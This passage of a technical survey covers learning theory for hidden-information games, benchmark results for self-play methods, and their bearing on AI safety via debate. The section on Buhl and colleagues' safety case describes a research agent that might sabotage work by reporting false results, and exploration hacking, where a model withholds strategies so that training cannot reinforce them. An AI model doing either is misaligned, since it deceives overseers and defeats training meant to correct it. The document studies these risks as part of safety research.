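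Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) proved in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* that learning is possible if the observations carry enough information about the hidden state. Their condition uses a matrix with one column per state, which gives the probability of each combination of the players' observations in that state. If there are S states, the game is α-weakly revealing when the S-th singular value of this matrix is always at least α, where α > 0. Two different mixtures of states then cannot produce the same distribution of observations.

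If the judge nods after 60% of statements when leaning towards Alice and after 40% when leaning towards Bob, the smaller singular value is 0.2. If those rates are 90% and 10%, it is 0.8. If the judge nods equally often in both states, the nods don't reveal which way the judge leans, and α is zero.

The algorithm keeps every model of the game whose likelihood on past episodes is close to the maximum. For each pair of complete plans, it estimates each player's payoff using whichever of those models is most favourable to that player, then plays an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. The number of episodes it needs is a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the length of the game and 1/α, divided by ε². There are so many plans that the algorithm is far too slow for all but tiny games.

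A game can be much larger when written as a tree. Liu and colleagues construct a game with two states, two actions and two observations whose tree needs at least 4^(H−1) information sets, or 262,144 with ten steps. In the other direction, every extensive-form game with perfect recall can be written as a weakly revealing game of polynomial size with α = 1. But the states of the new game are combinations of both players' information sets, so the bound grows with the product of the two players' information set counts, while the tabular rate grows with their sum. In the running example with hidden arguments, this can turn 222 information sets into 12,321 states.

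Outcome feedback makes the condition hard to meet. If the judge shows no reaction before the verdict, no single observation reveals the judge's leaning. A second theorem allows the information to emerge over several steps, but its bound grows like A^k, where k is the number of steps and A is the number of joint actions. After an opening statement, k has to cover the rest of the debate, so the bound again grows exponentially with the debate's length. A judge who reported a probability after each statement might solve this, provided the reports reflect what will decide the verdict.

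Against an arbitrary opponent, a learner who never sees the opponent's observations and moves can suffer regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes, for exponentially many episodes, even if the opponent plays one fixed strategy that the learner knows. Liu and colleagues prove that if each player can see the other's full record after each game, regret measured against the value of the game is of order √T over T episodes. A developer can provide that record in debate, but it has to include anything the opponent saw privately.

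### Opponents who adapt, and judges who forget

In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) considers an opponent who responds to the learner's recent strategies. Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what one fixed strategy would have earned if the opponent had adapted to it. Arora proves a policy regret bound of order √T, with a factor that depends on an Eluder dimension. This dimension has one part for errors about the environment and another for errors about the opponent's responses.

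The theorem requires the opponent's response to change smoothly with the learner's strategy, but an exact best response can switch abruptly. In the simultaneous bridge debate, Bob's best response is to always rebut safety if Alice argues cost 49% of the time, and to always rebut cost if she argues it 51% of the time. Bob could satisfy the assumption by randomising more when his options are nearly equal. The theorem also requires the observations to reveal enough about the environment, as do the theorems of Liu and colleagues.

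Learning can also take fewer samples when strategies need only recent history. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, show that recent observations and moves are enough for near-optimal play under filter stability, which roughly means that old information stops affecting beliefs about the current state. The number of samples is then quasi-polynomial, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. Their theorem covers potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from switching strategy, and it assumes that each player's state evolves independently. Debate generally satisfies neither condition. Filter stability would also fail if the judge remembered a concession from the opening statement.

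### Starting from expert debates

Recorded debates between strong players could replace some of the verdicts. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study learners who copy a pair of experts playing an equilibrium of a zero-sum Markov game. The quality of the copy depends on a concentrability coefficient, which compares how often a position appears in the expert data with how often it would be reached if the expert faced a player whose strategy exploits the copy.

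If the exploiting player lies in every debate and the experts lie in one out of a thousand, the coefficient is at least 1,000. Because the gap bound is proportional to the coefficient, the number of recorded debates needed for a given guarantee grows by a factor of a million. If the experts never lie, the coefficient is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the gap stays constant even with unlimited data. A debater trained only on honest debates may never learn to refute a lie, which resembles the failure Irving and colleagues feared in self-play.

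Asking the expert what to do in new positions solves this problem. The bound on the number of queries grows as 1/ε⁴ and linearly in the number of positions with a best-response oracle, and as 1/ε⁸ and the fourth power of the number of positions without one. For free-text debates, both bounds are as unhelpful as the tabular rate unless the learner can also generalise between positions.

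## Experiments on benchmark games

In small games, researchers can train players and then measure how far they are from equilibrium. Tuned learners get moderately close after playing far fewer games than the worst-case bounds suggest. In the largest comparison so far, fairly simple methods did best. The benchmark games have at most a few tens of millions of information sets. Self-play still fails when good play requires a long sequence of exact moves.

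### The usual test games

In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck, and a single round of betting follows. Each player has six information sets with two moves at each, or 12 information-set actions.

Leduc poker uses six cards, in three ranks and two suits. Each player gets a private card and bets. A public card then appears, and they bet again. Each round allows at most two raises. The first round has 36 information sets, from six private cards and six betting situations. The second has 900, because there are also five possible public cards and five ways for the first round to end without a fold.

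In liar's dice, the players roll in secret and take turns bidding on how many dice in total show a certain face. Each bid must be higher than the last, and the bidding ends when one player calls the other a liar and both reveal their dice. With one six-sided die each, there are 12 possible bids and 2^12 rising sequences of bids. Multiplying by the six possible rolls of a player's own die gives 24,576 information sets.

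In dark hex, players place stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides without seeing the other's stones. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Both games have a classical version, in which a player who tries an occupied cell picks another, and an abrupt version, in which the player loses the turn.

Most earlier work measured exploitability on Leduc or games of similar size. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) made exact measurement practical for the last five games in this table.

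| Game | Information sets | Positions in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 936 | 9,457 |
| Liar's dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 294,883 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 5.99 million | 19.9 billion |
| 3×3 dark hex | 6.07 million | 19.1 billion |
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 236 million |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion |
| 3×3 abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion |

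Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, list 52.4 million information sets for the larger dice game. They probably counted a roll of 1 and 2 separately from a roll of 2 and 1, and included finished games.

A training run of ten million moves visits each information set in Leduc more than 10,000 times on average. In abrupt dark hex, which is much larger, the same run can visit at most 37% of the information sets, so a network has to play well in positions it has never seen, which is closer to a debater's situation.

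### Measuring exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the exploitability gap, with payoffs from −1 to 1. Payoff differences on that scale are twice the differences in win probability, so halving the gap puts their figures on the win-probability scale used so far.

To calculate Alice's best response exactly, a program fixes Bob's strategy and multiplies the payoff at each ending by the probability that Bob's moves and chance lead there. Working backwards from Alice's last information sets, it adds up these weighted payoffs for each move and keeps the highest total, which counts towards the value of her previous move. The program by Rudolph and colleagues uses the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than these games' trees, and finds best responses in 11 to 47 seconds. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for this research, ran out of memory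 on all five games.

In larger games, researchers freeze a trained strategy and train a new opponent to beat it. The opponent's success gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. *NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten opponents per strategy in Battleship and in Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards. In one case, the opponents for two of a method's ten training runs did worse on average than a copy of the frozen strategy would have, so the measurement was uninformative about how exploitable those two strategies were.

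However, even an imperfect opponent can expose weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of this kind in the fighting game Street Fighter, where two-player training made strategies harder to exploit than single-player training did. But it concludes overall that existing methods struggle to learn strategies that resist exploitation in the game.

### Tabular methods perform alike after tuning

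Fiegel and colleagues compared IXOMD, Balanced OMD, Balanced FTRL and Adaptive FTRL on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the smaller version of liar's dice. On liar's dice, IXOMD's guarantee requires about 86,000 times as many episodes as Balanced FTRL's, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the two performed very similarly in practice.

Adaptive FTRL performed slightly worse. Its learning rates start very high, which helps early on, but they take a long time to fall low enough for further progress. A modified version with a gentler schedule performed slightly better than the other algorithms on average, though it has no tight guarantee.

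These results depend on tuning. Fiegel and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each algorithm on each game, and set the implicit exploration constant to a twentieth of the learning rate. With the learning rates from the theorems, performance was barely better than the theoretical bounds. They plotted the gaps but gave no table of episode counts, though their theorem lets readers calculate how pessimistic those bounds are. The last column of the table below uses the explicit constants for Balanced FTRL with Shannon entropy at 95% confidence.

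| Game | Information-set actions, both players | General rate, gap 0.1 | Balanced FTRL guarantee, gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 2,400 | 1.8 × 10^6 |
| Leduc poker | 2,184 | 2.2 × 10^5 | 5.9 × 10^8 |
| Liar's dice, one six-sided die each | 49,140 | 4.9 × 10^6 | 3.0 × 10^10 |

In Kuhn poker and liar's dice, learning still works with step sizes much larger than the theorems' worst-case settings. The same may be true of debate, but finding out would require several training runs, each with its own verdicts, and a way to tell which run came closest to equilibrium.

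### Neural methods from 2016 to 2023

Neural versions of the earlier algorithms appeared during these years. Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in 2016. It gives each player one network for the best response and another for the average policy. Players usually follow the average network, and use the best-response network about 10% of the time. The average network trains on a random sample, typically of two million of the player's past best-response moves, so it keeps learning from old behaviour. NFSP does not need to store every old strategy, but it converges slowly, like fictitious play.

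Deep CFR (2019) replaces the tables of counterfactual regret minimisation with a network that predicts the regret of each move. It gathers its data by external sampling, so in a debate it would need verdicts on every line of argument Alice could have taken. In tests in *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game implementations, Deep CFR nearly converged on Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but did poorly on Leduc.

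DREAM (2020) can learn from outcome feedback because it needs only complete plays of the game. It uses importance weights and reduces their noise with a learned prediction of the outcome. It subtracts this prediction from the result, divides by the probability of playing that line, and then adds the prediction back.

The method helps less with noisy verdicts than with board games. Suppose Alice plays a certain line in one debate out of 100, and it wins 60% of the time. The ordinary estimate has a variance of about 60. A perfect prediction of 0.6 lowers the variance to 24, and no prediction can lower it further because the rest comes from the judge's randomness. In dark hex, the sequence of moves determines the winner, so a perfect prediction could remove the variance completely.

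ESCHER, from 2023, avoids importance weights. It trains a network to estimate the value of each position under the current strategies, then estimates regrets from differences between these values. The learning player explores with a fixed random policy, so the probability that its own moves lead to a given information set stays constant during training. This probability scales all the regrets at that information set equally. Regret matching uses only the proportions of the regrets, so the algorithm doesn't need to divide out the probability. But Rudolph and colleagues point out that uniform exploration makes the relevant lines of play difficult to cover.

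R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics), which Julien Perolat and colleagues developed in 2021 and later used for the board game Stratego, is designed to produce a good last iterate. It penalises players for departing from a reference strategy, which stops the cycling of ordinary self-play. Once the players' strategies settle, they become the new reference, and training continues. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *NashPG* that the process converges to equilibrium if each stage is solved exactly, but this guarantee does not directly cover the neural version.

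Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, also penalises distance from a reference strategy, called the magnet. Each update maximises

expected payoff − α · (distance from the magnet) − (1/η) · (distance from the current strategy),

where both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With two arguments and an even magnet, the update is

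new log-odds = (old log-odds + η · payoff difference) / (1 + αη).

Suppose Alice argues cost 60% of the time in the bridge debate, while Bob rebuts cost 70% of the time. Her cost argument wins 38% of the time and her safety argument 62%, so the payoff difference is −0.24. With η = 1 and α = 0.1, her probability of arguing cost falls to 53.8%. Without the magnet it would fall to 54.1%. The difference is small, but the magnet pulls her towards the even split at every update, which damps the cycles.

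However, a fixed magnet usually leaves some exploitability. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play can approach such a regularised equilibrium in games with hidden information. Best-iterate convergence means that at least one strategy during training comes close to the equilibrium, though not necessarily the last.

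Rudolph and colleagues collected the games on which each method's original paper had reported results. Deep CFR is not in their list.

| Method | Exact exploitability | Estimated exploitability or matches against other players |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Leduc | – |
| DREAM | Leduc | Flop hold'em poker |
| ESCHER | Leduc, 2×2 Battleship | Dark chess, 5×5 dark hex, phantom tic-tac-toe |
| R-NaD | – | Stratego |
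| MMD | Leduc, small liar's dice, 2×2 abrupt dark hex | 3×3 abrupt dark hex, phantom tic-tac-toe |

All the exact results come from games with at most a few thousand information sets. In the larger games, the papers used different opponents and measures, so their results don't show which method was best.

### The 2025 comparison

A policy gradient method plays games with the current network, estimates how much better each move did than the player's average in that position, and makes the better moves more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard version, also limits how much one update can change the strategy. It often includes a bonus for randomness, which has much the same effect as MMD's even magnet.

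Researchers had generally treated PPO as a weak baseline in games with hidden information, because ordinary self-play can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had tuned PPO badly. They compared NFSP, ESCHER, R-NaD and the double oracle method PSRO with PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), which trains its value predictions partly in separate phases.

The experiment had two stages, using the five large games.

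1. For each of the seven algorithms on each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, or 5,250 runs.
2. They took the five best combinations for each algorithm and game, and trained each again with ten new seeds. This added 1,750 runs and prevented lucky results in the first stage from counting as success.

Each run lasted ten million steps, and the whole experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time. All the algorithms used networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. For most settings, Rudolph and colleagues multiplied the default value in existing code by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8.

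The three policy gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. ESCHER was uncompetitive on every game. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy gradient methods in a few cases but were usually worse. Matches between the trained players gave a similar ranking.

PSRO mostly failed. On the four board games, its median exploitability during tuning was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible. The best tenth of its settings scored at or below a cutoff of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. Training each best response up to 20 times longer raised that cutoff to between 0.88 and 0.97, probably because the fixed budget then allowed fewer responses. A few settings did find an exact equilibrium in classical dark hex with some seeds, but the first player has a deterministic winning strategy in that game, so there is no need to find the right mixture.

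In a check against MMD's original results, its estimated exploitability was about 0.14 on phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 on abrupt dark hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that the opponent used for the estimate would win 60% of games if it played each side half the time. The policy gradient methods did better than the alternatives but were still some way from equilibrium.

The size of the randomness bonus had a large effect on results. On average, they were best with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Someone who ran PPO with a default coefficient could easily conclude that the algorithm doesn't work for these games.

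Rudolph and colleagues do not consider their hypothesis proved. Four of the five games are similar, and the study includes only one algorithm from each of the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families. Better settings might exist outside the tested range, and early experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving after ten million steps. The policy gradient methods also started with a randomness coefficient taken from successful MMD experiments. This may have given them an advantage, although all the methods had the same number of tuning runs.

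### Full feedback on the same games

The same software can also run tabular algorithms with full feedback. After 512 iterations, their exploitability was as follows.

| Algorithm | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.102 | 0.287 | 0.193 |
| Basic CFR | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

Discounted CFR, which gives less weight to old regrets, came hundreds of times closer to equilibrium than fictitious play. It also came far closer than the MMD players, but it had access to the payoff at every ending in a game tree with billions of positions.

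### Follow-ups and challenges

Later work has supported the main result. Fan and Farina tuned several policy gradient methods on three of the five games and got lower exploitability than Rudolph and colleagues had reported. Their method, VRPO, reduced exploitability by at least another 15% after 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games each.

VRPO removes a source of noise that PPO usually leaves in. Suppose Alice opens a debate by arguing about cost, then chooses at random between a closing statement that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 30%. If she picks the better closing, ordinary PPO can credit her opening with an extra 20 percentage points, even though the opening didn't affect that choice. This noise tends to fade in single-player problems as the learner settles on the best moves, but it stays in games with hidden information because players at equilibrium often keep randomising.

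VRPO trains a network that sees both players' information and predicts the value of every available move. It uses the average of these predictions in place of the sampled move's value. Only training requires the extra information, so a debate developer with full transcripts could do the same. For free text, the set of moves would have to be small enough to average over. Fan and Farina handled this in the card game Dou Dizhu by splitting a choice among up to 27,472 moves into several choices with at most 35 options each. A language model also writes a statement in steps, one token at a time, but each step has far more options.

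In Dou Dizhu, VRPO learned from final results alone and beat the previous best program after about 82 million training games. This shows that outcome feedback can produce strong play in a very large game. The result doesn't establish a small exploitability gap, because nobody can calculate the gap for Dou Dizhu, and the game has three players.

R-NaD's poor result in 2025 may have come from its update rule. Like R-NaD, Yu and colleagues' method replaces the reference strategy in stages, but it uses standard policy gradient updates within each stage. Its exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods on Leduc, dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe.

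*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) challenged the use of an even magnet, because rewarding randomness pushes the player towards bad moves when most moves are bad. It instead uses a slowly moving average of the network's own weights as the magnet, which stops pulling the player towards moves it has learned to avoid. On standard small games, this did about as well as an even magnet or better. Its advantage was clearest in games where almost every sequence of moves leads to a forfeit. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, it converged within two million steps, while PPO with an even magnet learned nothing for about seven million.

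Averaging weights generally differs from averaging strategies, as the earlier network example showed, but the magnet was often less exploitable than the last iterate. The result is relevant to debate because most strings of words are useless arguments, so a pretrained language model would be a more sensible magnet than a uniform distribution over all words.

In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) studied harder versions of Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel, in which they replaced every decision with a walk across a grid. To make a move, a player had to reach the square assigned to it in exactly 10 or 20 steps, with five options at each step. A player who missed every square forfeited.

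A player who walks at random has at most a 1 in 39,000 chance of reaching a given square 10 steps away. At 20 steps, the chance is at most 1 in 500 million, and a training run of 16 million steps contains at most 800,000 such walks. In Goofspiel, ordinary self-play stalled at 10 steps and learned nothing useful at 20. The card game itself was no harder to solve, but the players couldn't discover how to make their moves. The secret line in the worst-case proof causes the same difficulty, because partial success earns no reward.

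Starting some games from positions in 1,000 recorded games solved the problem. The recorded players chose their cards at random but knew how to walk to the right squares. A debate developer could similarly start training from the middle of recorded debates.

Starting training games from recorded positions can cause errors when some information is hidden, because those positions may misrepresent how the opponent usually plays. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to show this, training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7. Starting half the games normally, and including the type of start in the network's input, greatly reduced the error.

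### Measured counts and worst-case bounds

For the five large games, the number of information sets underestimates the number of information-set actions, so using it gives a lower bound on the general rate. On phantom tic-tac-toe, the general rate at a gap of 0.14 is at least 3.1 × 10^8 games. MMD reached an estimated exploitability of 0.14 in ten million steps, which is at most two million games because every game takes at least five moves. That is less than 1% of the general rate. On abrupt dark hex, the general rate at a gap of 0.20 is at least 6.8 × 10^8 games, and training again used at most two million.

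Fan and Farina's runs used about 4.1 million games each. Their three benchmark games each have at least 15 million information sets, so after that many plays the general rate bounds the gap only by a number larger than 1, which guarantees nothing. The networks could do better because similar board positions often call for similar moves.

The comparison is less favourable if it includes tuning. Each algorithm had 150 tuning runs on each game, totalling up to 3 × 10^8 games, about the same as the general rate for phantom tic-tac-toe. A developer who already knew good settings could skip most of these runs. The MMD figures are also estimates from trained opponents, so the true gap may be larger.

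### What the benchmarks leave out

Rudolph and colleagues chose the best settings by calculating exploitability exactly. No program could calculate it exactly for debates in natural language, because there are too many possible statements. A developer would instead have to train new debaters to exploit the old ones, which would require more verdicts and could still miss a weakness.

Win rates between trained debaters are easier to measure but can be misleading. In the earlier bridge example with a gap of 0.3, Alice still won half her debates, just as an equilibrium player would.

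The benchmarks also have clear rules for deciding the winner, so although cards and dice add randomness, the payoff is certain once the players reveal everything. A debate judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and these experiments do not measure how many extra games a learner would need as a result.

The networks in the 2025 comparison had to learn their games from scratch. A pretrained language model can already produce relevant arguments, so it might avoid much of the blind search that made self-play fail in the grid games. Results from small networks with no prior knowledge can't show how many debates this would save.

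## Evidence from debate itself

A debater in training has to learn both how to beat its opponent and what the judge accepts. The exploitability gap combines the two, because failing to learn either one makes the debater win less often. Developers mainly want correct answers, so Lechner and colleagues count wrong answers instead of measuring the gap.

In their model, Alice proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question and then exchanges arguments with Bob. The judge names the answer that the transcript supports, and Alice wins if it is hers. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge actually uses. Every rule in the set is valid, meaning that on each question Alice can defend exactly one answer against all possible replies, and that answer is true. A mistake is a debate in which she proposes the false answer. She can't tell from the verdict alone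 whether she made one, because a false answer can win if Bob replies badly, and a true one can lose if she defends it badly.

If the judge is valid, a small gap guarantees that Alice makes few mistakes. Alice could win every debate by defending the true answer well, and Bob could win every debate in which she proposes a false one. If she proposes false answers in a fraction m of debates, Bob can keep her win rate at or below 1 − m, while her own best response would raise it to 1. The gap is therefore at least m, so at a gap of 0.05 she is wrong in at most 5% of debates. This bound doesn't cover mistakes she made earlier in training, which also count in Lechner and colleagues' measure.

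### A standard that permits coin flips

An example in the paper shows that the converse fails. In it, one recurring question, e, has an unknown answer, and an unlimited supply of other questions all have the answer no. Each debater makes a single argument, 0 or 1. On every question other than e, one of Alice's two arguments is sound, but she can't tell which.

| Question | Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob argues 0 | Verdict if Bob argues 1 |
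|---|---|---|---|
| e | Either | True answer | True answer |
| Any other | The sound one | No | No |
| Any other | The unsound one | No | Yes |

Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they answer no to every question except e, guess once on e, and learn the correct answer from the verdict.

Now suppose the debaters compete, and each minimises its worst-case regret. If every question is new, Alice has to guess which argument is sound, and a Bob who always argues 1 beats her half the time. She can't guarantee fewer than T/2 expected losses over T debates, so any strategy that never exceeds T/2 is optimal by this standard. One such strategy answers "no" to new questions, with a random argument, and flips a coin whenever the question is e. If the question is always e, Alice makes T/2 mistakes on average, even though she could have learned the answer from the first verdict.

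Lechner and colleagues prove that adversarial debaters can meet the worst-case standard without learning. They describe this as a case where adversarial debaters can't learn, but their proof doesn't show that. Another Alice could remember the verdict on e and repeat it, making at most one mistake while competing just as hard and meeting the same standard.

The exploitability gap would reveal the coin flipping, because Alice could raise her win rate on e from 50% to 100%. But on the new questions, the gap is also 0.5 for an Alice who always answers correctly. She loses half her debates because she doesn't know the sound arguments, and practice can't help because those arguments are different for each question. So reaching equilibrium can require debaters to learn things about the judge that don't affect their answers.

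### When Bob agrees too easily

Bob's objective also has to be chosen carefully, because his worst-case number of losses is the same for every strategy. Alice could defend the true answer perfectly in every debate, and he would then lose them all whatever he said, even if he always agreed with her.

In another of the paper's games, there is one question, and Alice picks an answer and one of two arguments. If she uses the strong argument, the judge names the true answer. If she uses the weak one, the judge names whichever answer Bob supports. A quarter of the time, she starts with the false answer and the weak argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she wins with this combination and has no reason to change it, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. If Bob always contradicts her, she wins only by using the true answer with the strong argument, and she finds that combination after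 1.5 losses on average.

Lechner and colleagues therefore subtract the debates that Bob could not have won. Let U be the number of debates in which Alice gives an irrefutable defence of the true answer. She makes no mistakes in those, so she makes at most T − U in total. Exactly one debater loses each debate, which gives

mistakes ≤ (Alice's losses) + (Bob's losses − U).

The second bracket is Bob's regret under the new definition. If both debaters keep their regret low, Alice makes few mistakes.

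### How many mistakes are unavoidable

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension, which equals the best deterministic learner's worst-case number of mistakes. The definition uses a tree in which, at each node, an adversary poses a question, the debaters choose an answer and a full transcript, and the adversary returns a verdict that fits at least one possible judge. A path's score is the largest number of mistakes implied by any judge that fits all the verdicts along it. The debaters pick the path with the lowest score, and the adversary picks the tree that maximizes that score. The score has to include past rounds because the debaters may not know which of their earlier answers were wrong.

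The game with the recurring question e has dimension 1. A game with dimension d can have a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and the judge says yes whenever a debater uses one secret argument. With d = 10 there are 40 arguments, and cooperating debaters can test two per debate, so they need 20 debates to test them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those debates, they make 10 mistakes whichever answer is true. The number of debates needed grows in proportion to the number of arguments, as with the secret line in the tabular lower bound, and so does the number of mistakes.

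Wrong verdicts multiply the number of debates and mistakes. If an adversary can reverse k verdicts and changes the first k yes verdicts to no, the debaters have to try every argument k + 1 times. With k = 5, the search takes 120 debates instead of 20, and alternating answers leads to 60 mistakes instead of 10. Lechner and colleagues prove that every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes in this game. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any set of judges with dimension d. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and proposes the answer that most copies favour. One copy, chosen at random, then conducts the debate and learns from the verdict.

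In debate, a small share of wrong verdicts can cause an error rate several times larger than that share. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the long-run error rate can approach the share of wrong labels.

Errors can do serious damage even when no adversary chooses them. In another example, the same answer is true for every question, and on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random get a true verdict 75% of the time. If they answer with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. But if the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of debates, whatever the arguments, true verdicts fall to two thirds of 75%, or 50%. The verdicts then contain no information about the answer, and every strategy is wrong half the time.

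These results suggest caution about unreliable judges, but they don't show how to train cooperative debaters. A developer can't directly reward debaters for making few mistakes, because the developer sees only the verdicts. Debate is also meant for models that the developer can't trust to pursue the truth together. Lechner and colleagues call cooperative training promising but underexplored.

### Why a safety case needs an equilibrium

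Buhl and colleagues aim for equilibrium because of what it would let a developer argue. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer can't check all of the agent's answers, so the argument relies on how the agent was trained:

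1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The equilibrium is over whole policies, which determine how the models debate every question. "Global" means that neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, including policies never tried in training.

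Buhl and colleagues see this target as useful because it's relatively well defined. A developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, without defining scheming or searching for it directly. The main danger they see is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. If Bob never uses his best rebuttals to a lie, he could still have a steady win rate and appear to have converged.

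This is a good reason to want an equilibrium when nobody can count mistakes, but it depends on the second claim, which depends on the judge. The proof that a small gap means few mistakes also requires a valid judge.

The first claim has three parts, and the support for them is uneven.

| Part of the equilibrium claim | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Efficient models exist that are at an approximate global equilibrium | A proof, which the developer would have to supply |
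| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| That local equilibrium is approximately global | A linear-time result for tabular games, and exploration guarantees that nobody yet knows how to provide |

Buhl and colleagues call the linear-time result weak evidence because a debate between language models isn't tabular. They also have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck before it reaches the global equilibrium. They describe their view that exploration hacking is the main failure mode as "mostly a hunch".

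### Evidence without an exploitability calculation

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence she wasn't holding back. As in the large benchmark games, the result is only a lower bound on how exploitable she is. A Bob who starts from the same model as Alice may also avoid the same arguments.

They also suggest drawing many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward better exploration could bring. The research group Arcadia Alignment built a related search as a cheap stand-in for training. In its main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the resulting debates. On this finite tree, the group could calculate how well each side would do if it picked the best of several samples at every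 turn. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500.

In tests on 28 programming, formal-proof and puzzle questions, picking better critiques did not significantly change the overall accuracy of the chosen solutions. The researchers consider this inconclusive because sampling noise could hide a small effect and stronger pressure on the proposer might change the result. The bigger limitation for testing equilibrium is that good arguments may be so rare that sampling misses them. If the model writes a winning critique once in 1,000 attempts, 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of including one.

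*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a test for its own protocol. Alice's expected payoff at equilibrium is high if she can break her case into well-supported subclaims that she can answer, and below a known threshold if she can't. A developer could use her average payoff to check whether training has succeeded. But the theorems behind this test assume that the players are near equilibrium. A high payoff could also mean that Bob is still bad at estimating probabilities, so the developer would need separate evidence about him. Measuring a payoff as small as the 1/256 that honest Alice is guaranteed in the earlier example would also take many debates.

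### A training run that barely changed the prover

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate and reported that the agents converged to degenerate strategies. The debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Alice, the prover, defended a candidate answer against Bob, the estimator. Both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge.

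Bob's reward for giving probability p to a subclaim was −(y − p)², where y is 1 if the judge found the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. Alice was rewarded for exposing Bob's errors and for subclaims that led to correct answers, and was penalized for moving away from the original model. Training lasted up to 100 iterations. Bob's weights were updated in every iteration and Alice's in every fifth, so hers were updated at most 20 times.

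Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her policy changed little from the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not improve steadily either, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

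Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. Incoherent subclaims make the verdicts noisy, which keeps Bob from learning good probabilities, and Alice then gets too weak a signal to improve. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, although they acknowledge in their limitations that small models and limited computing power probably contributed.

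The measurements don't show convergence to a bad equilibrium. Alice finished with almost the same strategy she started with, and Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The sample debate also doesn't look like an equilibrium of the original protocol, because if Bob says 0.5 about everything, an Alice who knows which claims are true can gain 0.5 in the last round every time.

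Poor optimisation is the best-supported explanation. Twenty updates are very few, but more debates might not have helped if each update barely changed the policy. The judge may also have contributed, since Guan and Hou report that rewards were only weakly related to correctness. The judge was much more capable than the debaters, though, and struggled partly because their claims made little sense. The experiment can't separate these causes, but Guan and Hou propose follow-ups that could, such as checking the judge's consistency first, training Bob separately, and freezing him while Alice learns.

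Even a successful run of this design would have provided little evidence about learning from a single verdict, because Bob received a label for each subclaim the judge assessed.

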